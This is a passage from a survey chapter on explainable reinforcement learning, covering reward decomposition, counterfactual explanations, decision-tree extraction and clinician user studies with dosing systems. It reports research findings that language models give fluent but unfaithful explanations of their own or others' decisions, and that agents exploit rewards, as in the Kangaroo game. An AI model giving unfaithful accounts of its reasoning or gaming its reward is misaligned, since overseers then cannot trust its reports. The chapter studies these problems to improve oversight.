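The evaluation describes one sample flight of about 315 steps, in which the aircraft curves around the zone and reaches its target. The zone's coordinates have the highest scores between steps 150 and 200, when the aircraft passes close by, and the target scores highest after that. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift in priority from safety to reaching the goal.

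The charts do not establish that interpretation. A gradient of the highest Q-value shows which inputs affect the agent's estimate of its expected return, but those inputs may not affect its choice between turning and holding. For example, if moving the zone a mile closer lowered the Q-values of all three actions by 30, the zone would score highly but the aircraft would still choose the same action. A gradient of the difference between two actions' Q-values would better answer a controller's question.

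The gradient for the zone's coordinates may also be misleading, because the chapter describes a single zone that always lies in the same place. If the zone never moved during training, the network could not learn how to respond to a different position, and the gradient measures its response to a change that never occurred in training. To test whether the zone causes the turns, the researchers could retrain the agent with zones in many places, then move the zone and see whether the aircraft turns differently.

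The study included no such test and no controllers. It also left out other aircraft, although keeping aircraft apart is central to a controller's job. The chapter mentions reward decomposition among its analyses but reports no decomposed values, and elsewhere lists it as a planned addition. The chapter is best read as an early demonstration that a saliency display can be attached to a routing agent.

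### Reward decomposition

A controller who receives a recommendation to turn an aircraft may well ask "Why turn instead of holding the heading?" The answer lies in what each action is expected to lead to. If the reward is a sum of meaningful parts, the action value is too:

Q(s, a) = Q_conflict(s, a) + Q_delay(s, a) + Q_fuel(s, a)

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues explain why an agent prefers one action to another by subtracting one action's components from the other's. Suppose the agent's estimates are as follows.

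| Component | Turn | Hold heading | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict with other aircraft | −2 | −9 | +7 |
| Delay | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Fuel | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | −6 | −10.5 | +4.5 |

The turn scores 2.5 points worse on delay and fuel combined, but 7 points better on conflict. Conflict avoidance alone therefore justifies the turn under the designers' weighting of the three factors.

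Three components are easy to read, but a reward function may have a dozen. For such cases, Juozapaitis and colleagues define the minimal sufficient explanation, which consists of two short lists. The list of advantages contains the fewest positive differences that together exceed the total disadvantage d. In the example, the 7 points for conflict are enough on their own because d is 2.5.

The list of disadvantages shows why every listed advantage is necessary. It is the smallest set of negative differences whose total size exceeds v, the sum of the listed advantages excluding the smallest. With only one listed advantage, v is 0, so a single disadvantage is enough, and the rule picks the largest, which is delay. The controller reads "less conflict, despite more delay", with no mention of fuel.

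Closer decisions need longer lists. Suppose the gain on conflict were only 2, and the turn also avoided turbulence worth 1.5. Neither gain alone exceeds 2.5, so both go on the list. Then v is 2. The delay of 2 does not exceed v, so fuel must also go on the list. All four components are now necessary, and the controller can see that the decision is close.

The method needs a reward that splits into parts people understand, and it usually requires some control over how the agent is trained. If each component is trained separately, the delay estimate assumes that all later actions will minimise delay, while the conflict estimate assumes that they will minimise conflict. Their sum then doesn't correspond to any flight the aircraft could make. Juozapaitis and colleagues saw this problem in a small grid world, where an agent trained this way stood next to a treasure and walked into a wall until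 time ran out. Its estimate for gold assumed that it could still go back for the gold, while its estimate for treasure assumed that it would take the treasure.

Their remedy is to update every component for the same next action, the one with the highest total:

Q_c(s, a) moves towards r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺), where a⁺ maximises the sum of all components in s′

The estimates provably converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks, but the network's errors also fell almost to zero in the grid world.

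Examining the components separately can reveal faults hidden in the total. Designers often add shaping rewards, which are small bonuses that guide an agent while it learns. In a simulated moon landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that bonuses for speed and for distance from the landing pad determined almost every choice. The crash penalty had little effect, even near the ground. They also found large positive estimates for components that could only be negative, and traced the error to the software that adjusts the network's weights. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, by MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, extends the approach to actor-critic methods, a broad family of RL algorithms, as an aid to developers.

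Even correctly trained components omit a lot of information. A conflict value of −9 could mean a 9% chance of a 100-point loss or a certain loss of 9, and a controller would treat those very differently. Concerns outside the reward, such as Eastfield's dependence on a single power line, have no component. If a shield has replaced the policy's action, the policy's values do not explain the replacement.

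The estimates can also be inaccurate. *xSRL* (2024) explains actions by their estimated risk and task progress, and compares these explained values with the agent's own. Among agents with an added safety mechanism, the lowest error for risk was 33.2% on a normalised scale, enough to reverse the risk ranking of two similar actions.

### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual state shows what would have to be different for the policy to choose another action. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) finds the smallest such difference by exhaustive search. The distance between two states is the sum of the changes in their numerical inputs, plus one for each categorical input that differs. The search tries all states one unit from the present state, then two, and so on, until the action changes. It only needs to run the policy, and its result is exact because it queries the policy itself instead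 of an imitation.

The same search finds the region around the present state in which the action stays the same. Elashkin and Grumberg tested it on a simulated taxi. When the trained taxi picked up a passenger, the region contained three states that differed only in the passenger's destination, which should not affect a pickup. When the taxi was driving south, the region contained 125 states. A half-trained version drove the wrong way from the same spot, and its region contained one state, so any small change to the state would have changed the action.

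A small region is therefore a warning sign for some actions and normal for others. The result also depends on the units. A 10-degree turn is a large change if the analyst counts heading in single degrees, but the smallest possible change if the analyst counts in steps of 10 degrees. The exact search is better suited to problems with few, discrete inputs than to a power grid with thousands of continuous ones.

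The smallest change to a state that would alter the agent's decision may be impossible to make. *RACCER* therefore searches only states that the agent could reach from its current state, or could have reached from an earlier one. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares three versions of RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, a neural network that learns from recorded states to generate new ones. The comparison covered 100 decisions in a simulated bicycle hire scheme, where the task was to move bicycles between five stations, with 38 inputs.

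| Method | Time per explanation | Plausible states | Inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under 1 millisecond, after many hours of training | 82% | 69% |
| RACCER, tree search | 191 seconds | 100% | 31% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 100% | 57% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 100% | 59% |

A state is "plausible" if it passed three capacity checks, such as whether every station had room for the bicycles it held. The reachable-state methods always pass because they draw every state from the simulator, so their explanations can be no more realistic than the simulator. Nearly one in five of the generated states fails, and these would show an operator a situation that cannot exist.

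None of the reachable-state searches meets the grid dispatcher's ten-second limit, and the slowest would finish after the decision is due. Computing counterfactuals in advance for the most likely alarms might avoid the delay. An investigator has more time and could use RACCER-Rewind, which looks for earlier actions that would have led to a different decision. Gajcin and colleagues did not test any of the explanations on users.

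### Counterfactual outcomes

Answering "What happens if we hold the heading instead?" requires a forecast. The usual method is to run a simulator twice from the present state, once with each action, and let the policy or a named person make the later choices. Both runs should have the same wind and traffic, so that any difference comes from the action. Repeating this for a hundred sets of conditions might show that the aircraft comes too close to another in nine cases if it holds its heading and in two if it turns, and that turning delays its arrival by two minutes. With a penalty of 100 points for coming too close, these results would correspond to the −9 and −2 in the table above, but in a form that a controller can use.

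The agent can also learn to make such forecasts itself. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) explains an action by the outcomes expected at each future step instead of by a single total. *Explaining An Agent's Future Beliefs Through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* estimates when the agent expects a reward, how large it will be and how confident the agent is of getting it. Existing game-playing agents needed only some retraining to make these estimates and lost little performance.

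If the agent's forecast differs from a simulator's, the agent may have learned something false, as Yau and colleagues' blackjack agent had. Testers can compare both forecasts with what happened after an action was taken. They have no such record for an action that nobody took, so its forecast depends on the simulator or on past cases in which somebody chose that action.

### Reasons in ordinary language

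Few controllers or doctors want to read bar charts of Q-values. Since 2025 researchers have built systems in which a language model chooses explanation tools, runs them on a policy and writes up the results in plain sentences. The risk is that the language model writes a sensible account of how to play the game that doesn't match how this policy plays it.

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) measured this with three policies for Crafter, a survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights monsters. They trained one policy to look for diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters. The language model answered 41 questions, such as why a policy had made a pickaxe instead of a sword, or when it would sleep.

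A second language model used each answer to make five predictions about what the policy would do if a particular detail of the situation were different. The researchers made each change, ran the policy and counted the correct predictions to score the answer's faithfulness. A language model with no tools scored 0.14, and one with tools and a fixed procedure scored 0.17. Both scored 0.99 for fluency. A dashboard of the tools' output, with no language model to write it up, scored 0.20 for faithfulness and 0.26 for fluency.

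Kim and colleagues' method, FAX, tests the claims in a language model's draft explanation. If the draft says that an aircraft should turn because of traffic from the east, the system removes that traffic from the input and runs the policy again. If the policy then keeps the aircraft on its heading, the system keeps the claim. If the policy still turns the aircraft, the system deletes or rewrites the claim. If the test is inconclusive, the system leaves the claim out or marks it as uncertain. FAX raised the faithfulness score to 0.46, compared with 0.18 when the language model reflected on its draft without running any tests, so the improvement came from the tests rather than the rewriting.

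A score of 0.46 means that fewer than half the predictions came true. The share of true sentences could be higher, because the second model may have derived a bad prediction from a true sentence. The comparison may also favour FAX somewhat. An answer that reports the result of a tested change makes similar changes easy to predict, and Kim and colleagues did not give the other systems an equal number of chances to query the policy. No people took part. FAX also used more than twice as much text as the same system without testing, which would matter to a dispatcher with three minutes.

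Testing claims one at a time can also delete a true reason. If traffic from the east and a storm ahead would each be enough to cause the turn, the turn still happens when only the traffic is removed, so the system deletes traffic as a reason. The two alarms on the pump pose the same problem. A careful tester would remove the causes together as well as separately.

Familiar tasks can make a narrator look better than it is. Kim and colleagues also tested explanations of classifiers trained on well-known data, including criminal records used to predict reoffending. On the reoffending task, a language model with no tools scored 0.78, when guessing would have scored 0.5. After the researchers retrained the classifier without the number of prior crimes, the score fell to 0.54. The model had apparently been describing what usually predicts reoffending, and it could not detect that this classifier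 worked differently. In the same way, a narrator could describe standard dosing and so hide from a doctor that a policy is unusual. Tests should therefore include policies that have been made unusual on purpose.

#### When a language model explains itself

A language model that makes a decision can also generate an explanation for it. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a way to test that explanation. The tester changes one factor in the prompt, then checks whether the decision flips and whether the explanation mentions that factor. A faithful explanation mentions the factors that flip the decision and leaves out those that do not. The paper proposes using RL to reward models for faithful explanations.

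*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that RL that rewards only correct answers increased the number of unfaithful reasoning steps behind correct answers in small language models, though larger models may behave differently. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) penalised unsupported steps individually, which reduced false statements without making the answers less accurate. Both papers examine whether the evidence supports each step. A well-supported step may still play no part in the decision, so a model's stated reasons need the same tests as a narrator's.

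### Which method answers which question

Kim and colleagues also match explanation methods to users' questions. In their scheme, feature importance can answer "why" but not "why not" or "what if". The table below extends this matching to the methods in this section.

| Question | Method | What it needs | Typical failure | Test of faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs led to this action? | Feature attribution | The network's weights or many runs of the policy, and a rule for unknown inputs | People read a purpose into the scores | Change high- and low-scoring inputs to other realistic values and compare the effects |
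| Why this action and not that one? | Reward decomposition | A reward with meaningful parts, and components trained together | Values hide timing and probability, and omit whatever the reward omits | Compare each component with the return collected in simulation |
| What would have to change for a different action? | Counterfactual state | Runs of the policy, plus a simulator if the state must be reachable | The state is impossible or out of reach, or the search is too slow | Run the policy in the new state and check that someone can bring that state about |
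| What happens if we do something else? | Counterfactual outcome | A simulator or learned forecasts, and a statement of who acts next | Errors in the simulator look like facts | Compare forecasts with recorded outcomes wherever somebody took that action |
| Can I have the reason in words? | Language model with tested claims | The tools above, and permission to run the policy on altered inputs | Fluent text describes a typical policy instead of this one | Derive predictions from the text and run the policy, including on deliberately odd policies |

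## Explain or simplify the whole policy

An assessor approving a dosing system for a year of use can't read an explanation of every dose, and neither can a developer deciding what to retrain. Both need to know how the policy behaves across the situations it will meet, including ones nobody has thought to ask about. They can watch a well-chosen sample of its behaviour or insist on a policy simple enough to read. Watching a sample is possible with almost any policy, but it can miss an important situation. A readable policy covers every situation, but it may perform worse or become too long to follow.

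### Behaviour summaries

Most of what an agent does is uninformative, like an hour in slow traffic. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, therefore pick out the states in which the choice of action matters most, judged by the agent's own action values:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The importance I(s) is the difference in value between the best and worst actions in state s. The algorithm runs the agent in a simulator and keeps a short list of the states with the largest differences. It saves a clip of the steps around each one, because a single frame is hard to interpret. In Amir and Amir's experiments, the algorithm produced five 40-step clips from 50 simulated games.

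The table ranks four states for the delivery vehicle that drives slowly over the icy bridge. In the last state, a child is standing on the short road, but the vehicle's training included no children and its network does not respond to them.

| State | Best action (value) | Worst action (value) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the bridge, icy | Crawl (15.8) | Full speed (7.0) | 8.8 |
| At the junction, road clear | Short road (13.2) | Ring road (11.1) | 2.1 |
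| On the bridge, dry | Full speed (19.0) | Crawl (17.0) | 2.0 |
| At the junction, child on the short road | Short road (13.2) | Ring road (11.1) | 2.1 |

A summary with room for one clip would show the vehicle slowing down on ice, which is reassuring, but an assessor most needs to see the state with the child. If hitting the child carries the same 100-point penalty as a crash, the short road is worth −101 and the true gap is about 112. The agent hasn't learned this, so the state ranks no higher than an ordinary junction. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important.

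Rare states are also likely to be missing from the simulations altogether. If a child appears on one trip in 1,000, the chance of seeing one in 50 simulated trips is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. An assessor who wants to check how the policy responds to children therefore has to add one to the simulated road.

Within these limits, summaries help people judge an agent. Amir and Amir asked 40 people to choose the better of two Pac-Man players. The odds of a correct choice were 2.4 times as high with highlights as with random clips, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of the game. The opening clips were misleading because the strongest player took more risks early. But viewers' confidence didn't track their accuracy. For the pair of players where highlights clearly led to more correct choices than random clips, people felt no surer of their choice. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers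 can't tell what a short summary has left out.

The highest-ranked states are often near-copies of each other, so a variant of the algorithm compares each new state only with the most similar one already on the list. This made the two players closest in skill easier to tell apart. *I Don't Think So* (2021) describes summaries for developers who are about to release an update. They are made of clips in which the old and new agents would act differently.

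*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) replaces the clips with text. It turns 50 episodes into written descriptions, and a language model summarises the patterns. One agent reached its goal in every test run, but its summary mentioned needless turns when obstacles were close together. People preferred these summaries to clips and were at least as good at identifying agents from the summaries. The language model can still report a pattern that isn't there, so each claim needs testing against the policy. Fifty episodes will also miss rare events, whether a person or a program reviews them.

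### Extract a decision tree from a neural policy

A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as "Is the bridge icy?" Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a widely used procedure for turning a neural policy into a tree:

1. Run the original policy in a simulator and record the states it visits.
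2. Query the original policy for its action in each recorded state.
3. Weight each state by the cost of the worst mistake there, V(s) − min Q(s, a), where V(s) is the return that the original policy expects from state s. Draw a training sample in which heavier states appear more often.
4. Fit a decision tree to the sample with a standard algorithm.
5. Run the new tree, add the states it visits to the record, and go back to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

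Step 5 matters because an imperfect copy ends up in situations that the original avoids. A tree that lets the vehicle drift towards the edge of the bridge has to learn how to recover, but the original policy's trips contain no examples of this. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that copies trained only on states the original reached did worse than copies trained on the states they reached themselves.

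If the original policy always takes its highest-valued action, the weight in step 3 equals the importance score in HIGHLIGHTS. An icy-bridge state is then about four times as likely to enter the sample as a junction state (weights of 8.8 and 2.1), so a small tree uses its few branches for states where mistakes are serious. The weighting also has the same blind spot as the importance score, since it gives no extra weight to the state with the child.

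On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that played perfectly, while the same procedure without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. Trees are also much easier for software to check. For five game states, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs could move before the action changed. This took under three seconds per state for the tree. For a neural network, a specialised tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

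Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove that a 31-node tree would never lose a simplified, one-player Pong. The software found a counterexample in which the ball started near the edge of the screen and the paddle wavered and could miss it. They added one node at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in that region, then proved that the repaired tree never loses. A comparable repair would probably be hard to make by editing a network's weights.

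The original network did not make that mistake, so the extraction had introduced it. An assessor who receives a tree therefore has to ask whether the tree or the network will control the equipment. If the tree will, the assessor can read the policy directly. If the network will, every disagreement between the two is an error in the explanation, and the developer should report how often they disagree, especially in states where a mistake has serious consequences. Some networks cannot be approximated well by a small tree, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that trees extracted in such cases perform poorly. Even where extraction works, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

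### Learn a readable policy directly

A developer can avoid the errors that come from imitating an opaque policy by training a readable one from the start. Saulières counts 54 works that train a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable imitation to an opaque policy.

Trees are hard to train because their tests are all-or-nothing. A small change to a threshold usually changes no decisions, so the training algorithm has no useful gradient to follow. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called SYMPOL. The tree rounds each test to a yes or no when it acts, but the algorithm calculates updates as if there were no rounding. A neural network estimates values during training but does not choose actions. The trees average about 50 nodes and performed about as well as neural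 policies in most of the test tasks. Training is less stable, though, because a change to the top test can send every state down a different branch.

A policy can also be a short program. Kohler and colleagues print one for a game in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. With x for position and v for velocity, the program calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

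- Push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- Do nothing: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- Push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the valley floor, at x = −0.5, a car moving right at 0.02 gets scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. A car moving left at the same speed gets 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. The car pushes in the direction it is already moving, which builds up its swing. Anyone can check this policy by hand, but few people would see the strategy from the nine coefficients alone.

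For tasks with camera images, a decision tree over raw pixels would not make sense to a person. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoBots, agents that use named concepts between the image and the decision. They identify the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as distance and speed, and pass these to a tree extracted with VIPER. In a skiing game, the tree steers right because the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels away. On nine Atari games, SCoBots scored about as well overall as networks that worked from pixels.

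Delfosse and colleagues took nearly perfect object positions from the game's memory. A vehicle on a real road would need a detector to find objects, and that detector would probably be an opaque network. An assessor could then use the tree to trace decisions only from the detector's output onwards, and would have to test the detector separately.

### Find a fault by reading the policy

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse and colleagues read their agent's tree and found that the agent placed its paddle mainly by comparing its height with the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the opponent's height and the ball's are almost perfectly correlated (99.6%), and copying the opponent works as long as the opponent behaves normally.

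Ordinary neural agents had the same weakness, although their saliency maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, as one would expect from a sensible player. Delfosse and colleagues tested for this weakness by making the opponent invisible while it kept playing, and both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. The saliency maps fit both the right strategy and the wrong one, whereas the tree showed which comparison led to the action.

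Deleting the opponent from the agent's list of objects and retraining the agent fixed the fault. The new agent could play both the normal game and the version with the invisible opponent. An equivalent fault in a dosing policy might be a branch that tests the hour of a reading instead of the patient's blood pressure. A developer could remove the hour from the inputs, retrain the policy, and check it on patients whose readings came at unusual times.

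Some faults lie in the reward rather than the inputs. In the game Kangaroo, a mother is supposed to climb up and rescue her young, but agents learned to punch monkeys on the ground floor because that earned more points. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the young kangaroo, and the agent then completed the level. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) reports a third kind of fault, in a SYMPOL agent that had to reach a goal without stepping in lava. The agent's tree showed that it had not learned the task, and it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. The remedy was to retrain it with varied layouts.

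For the Pong and lava agents, researchers read the policy, suspected a fault and changed the environment to confirm it. Reading alone would not have been enough, because the Pong tree looks wrong only to someone who knows that the opponent might stop following the ball.

### Should high-stakes systems use only interpretable policies?

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) write that neural networks are "typically not an option" where people need verification and accountability. There is a good case for this position. If a decision tree controls the equipment, its account of which tests led to an action is faithful by construction. Software can also prove properties of the tree that it cannot prove for most networks. A pharmacist with no training in machine learning can object to a threshold, and a developer can change it.

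The price depends heavily on the task. Ringer and Tokic extracted trees of up to 1,024 leaves, or end points, from neural policies and compared the average returns:

| Task | Neural policy | Extracted tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Swim | 355 | 355 |
| Land a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Run (simulated two-legged cheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walk on two legs | 3,917 | 1,815 |

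The tree performs almost as well as the network on the pole and swimmer tasks, and better on the landing task, perhaps because the network had overfitted. On the running and walking tasks, the trees lose about half the return. The walking tree's results also varied far more from run to run than the network's, which could matter more than the average in a real machine.

A bigger tree can recover some of the lost performance. Bastani and colleagues' tree for the cheetah scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for its network, but the tree had 9,757 nodes, which is too many for people to read in practice. Software can still analyse it.

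Pruning instead starts with a large tree and removes nodes. Ringer and Tokic's best method runs the tree, counts how often it uses each node, removes the least-used ones and measures the return again. If the return has dropped too far, the method puts nodes back. On a version of the landing task with continuous thrust, this cut the tree from 1,024 leaves to 32, and the average return fell from 237 to 206, compared with 262 for the network. Returns varied widely between landings, and some mid-sized trees did worse than the small one, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

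Ringer and Tokic warn that some rarely used nodes are crucial. Their method protects a node only if removing it lowers the return in the test runs. A branch that handles a blocked airway or a broken power line may never be used in those runs, so the method could delete it without lowering the measured return. An assessor should ask for the method's record of deleted branches and for tests in which these emergencies occur.

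Kohler and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison, with about 40,000 small policies in the form of trees, weighted sums and small neural networks. Instead of human readers, they used the time a computer needs to work out one action as a proxy for the effort of following a single decision, and the length of the written-out program as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees did well on time because each decision uses only one path, but a small network could beat a tree on length. The best trade-off between return and simplicity came from a small network on a landing task and from a tree on Pong. No policy solved Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 inputs, and the grid policy in the dispatcher's example has several hundred inputs.

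The policies are for games and simulated robots, and neither team asked people to read them. Ringer and Tokic concede that a large tree with familiar attributes may be easier to understand than a small one without them.

A ban on opaque policies would therefore be too blunt. On hard control tasks the lost performance could injure people, and a tree with 1,000 leaves would comply with the ban without helping anyone understand the system. A more defensible rule would require the developer to justify using an opaque policy. The developer would build the best readable policy they can, have its intended readers try to predict what it will do, and use a network only if it is measurably safer. By that standard there is little reason to use a network to balance a pole. Where a network is safer, the developer can still make part of the system readable, for instance with small trees that explain the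 shield around the network. The developer could also let the policy make fewer decisions.

### Low blood pressure in intensive care

*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies that approach to hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat it with fluids, vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), or both, and often disagree about which to use. The framework identifies situations where they disagree and makes recommendations only in those situations.

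Zhang and colleagues used data from 15,653 intensive-care stays, divided into hours, with 123 variables describing the patient. They kept the hours in which mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg. An algorithm learned from doctors' past choices which variables matter when judging two patients to be similar. An hour counted as a decision point if, among very similar cases, at least two treatments had each been given to 20 or more patients.

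The algorithm then grouped the decision points into regions. It split a region further if patients who got different treatments also differed clearly in condition, because the effect of the treatment would then be hard to separate from that of the illness. This reduced 102,844 hourly records to 19 decision regions. With so few states, a standard calculation can find the best treatment for each one without a neural network. The whole policy fits on one chart beside what doctors did. Zhang and colleagues drew this chart for three definitions of the reward, based on survival, the probability of death and blood pressure.

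Much of the policies' advice made clinical sense, such as recommending less treatment for patients with milder hypotension. In region 2, patients' blood pressure was only just low and most other measurements were unremarkable. Doctors often gave these patients vasopressors, while two of the three policies advised no treatment. Zhang and colleagues thought that giving no treatment might be reasonable.

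Other advice looked doubtful. In region 6, the policy recommended more fluid along with vasopressors, although patients there had already received a lot of fluid and needed extra oxygen. Doctors may have limited fluid for fear of it entering the lungs. In regions 17 and 18, which held the patients with the most severe hypotension, two of the three policies recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients tended to do badly whatever doctors did, so the algorithm estimated little benefit from treating them.

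All three policies scored better than current practice in estimates from the historical records, but two of them advised leaving the sickest patients untreated. This advice was not visible from the scores alone, but it was easy to spot on a chart with 19 regions. Clinicians' comments on earlier versions had also led the team to add variables and concentrate on patients with low pressure, and the survival-based policy's estimated gain over current practice rose from 0.15 to 0.37.

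The chart is readable partly because it omits doses and specific drugs and reduces each region to a set of averages, which could hide two groups of patients who need opposite treatments. It also does not show why doctors disagreed with the policy. Zhang and colleagues read the notes of 50 patients for whom this happened. The notes contained plans, such as reducing vasopressors as tolerated, but no reasons for particular decisions, so the team could not tell whether the doctors had seen something that the data lacked.

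## Test whether explanations improve people's decisions

A decision tree that controls a dosing system shows exactly how the system chooses, but a doctor who reads it may still give the wrong dose. Whether an explanation improves a decision depends on the reader as well as the policy, so developers have to show it to people and measure what they choose. Few researchers do this. Saulières counts 238 works directly within explainable RL, of which only 55 include a user study. The same number compare their explanations with another method's. The share with user studies has hardly changed from an earlier survey, cited in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), which found them in 16 of 74 papers.

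Papers make claims about how explanations affect users more often than they test those claims. Mehmeti and colleagues, for example, write that their saliency charts increase trust in the aircraft-routing agent, but they do not report measuring trust. The review *Reinforcement Learning for decision support in defense and security* describes similar gaps in military and security applications, where researchers have hardly explored how to explain a policy to the person who has to decide, and over half of the articles did not test their policies empirically.

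### The AI Clinician experiments

The AI Clinician, which suggests treatment for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), learned from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients. For each four-hour period, it assigns the patient to one of 750 states (groups of similar cases) and suggests doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressor. Doctors disagree widely about the right doses, and no reference answer exists.

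*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an explanation changes what doctors prescribe. Each of 86 intensive-care doctors completed 16 trials on a computer, the first four for practice. In each trial, the doctor read a patient's data and chose both doses for the next hour. Every doctor worked under all four conditions in the table, with different patients in each. The dose change is the absolute difference from what doctors prescribed for the same patients when they saw only the data.

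| Shown with the patient's data | Average change in fluid dose | Time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 83 seconds |
| Doses other doctors gave to similar patients | 70 ml/h | 83 seconds |
| The AI's doses | 90 ml/h | 79 seconds |
| The AI's doses and an explanation | 85 ml/h | 83 seconds |

The AI's advice had a statistically significant effect of about the same size with or without the explanation. The average change in vasopressor dose was 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. Doctors also gave the explanation low ratings for usefulness, averaging 2.2 among trainees and 2.0 among senior doctors on a scale from 1 to 5. These ratings did not correlate with how closely a doctor followed the explained advice, so a questionnaire would have been a poor way to measure the explanation's influence.

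The explanation listed the five readings on which the patient most resembled the average patient in the assigned state. This list helps explain why the system put the patient in that state, but not why it recommends a certain dose for that state or what effect it predicts the dose will have. Some doctors also said the listed readings made no physiological sense as reasons. The experiment is therefore good evidence against this kind of list, but weak evidence about explanations that compare the outcomes of two doses.

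A second experiment used richer explanations and a more realistic setting. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), by Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, describes a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a nurse played by a researcher. Each doctor examined six patients, prescribed both drugs, saw an AI recommendation on a large screen and could then change the doses. Four recommendations were safe, and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses. The researchers wrote all six, so the experiment tested how doctors react to such a system, not the quality of the AI Clinician's advice.

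Four explanations appeared on the screen together:

- a sentence on how far the recommended action's Q-value exceeded those of the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of dying soon
- the five most important inputs
- the three past cases that had most influenced training

Nineteen doctors wore glasses that recorded where they looked. On average, they looked at the AI screen 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. They looked at an explanation 94 times on average when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out a difference. The doctors' ratings of the explanations did not correlate with how much attention they gave them.

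The design limits what we can conclude about the explanations. Each patient's explanations were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so their wording could not indicate whether a dose was dangerous. Every doctor saw explanations with the advice, so there is no baseline for measuring their effect. Glances also show only where doctors looked, not how they interpreted what they saw.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 participating doctors across 228 cases, although the eye tracker worked for only half of them. The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones. Counting cases in which they asked for senior help, the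 figure for unsafe doses was 92%. A nurse following a script then argued for one of the unsafe doses, and two junior doctors gave way.

Most of the doctors thus caught most of the dangerous advice, but they had no time pressure and the unsafe doses were extreme. A moderately wrong dose on a busy night would probably be harder to catch. The study also had no comparison group that saw no explanations, so nobody can tell whether the explanations helped.

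### Why a shift towards the advice is not a benefit

Suppose a doctor plans to give 100 ml/h of fluid, the system recommends 400, and the doctor reads the explanation and gives 300. Both reports on the simulation measure such a change with this formula:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

Here the influence is 200/300, or 0.67, whether the patient badly needs fluid or already has lungs filling with it. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between safe and unsafe advice, although doctors would have stopped the unsafe doses almost three times as often.

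*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) defines an explanation's actionability as its ability to affect or change human behaviour. By this definition, an explanation that led a doctor to prescribe a harmful dose would count as actionable. The paper also recommends measuring how well people perform the task. This is the safer measure because it requires a standard for the right decision.

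With such a standard, a tester can distinguish over-reliance, which is following the advice when it is wrong, from under-reliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Suppose grid dispatchers make 200 decisions with a recommendation alone and another 200 with a recommendation and an explanation. In each set, 160 recommendations are right and 40 are wrong. Each cell below gives the count without the explanation, then the count with it.

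| | Dispatcher follows the advice | Dispatcher rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
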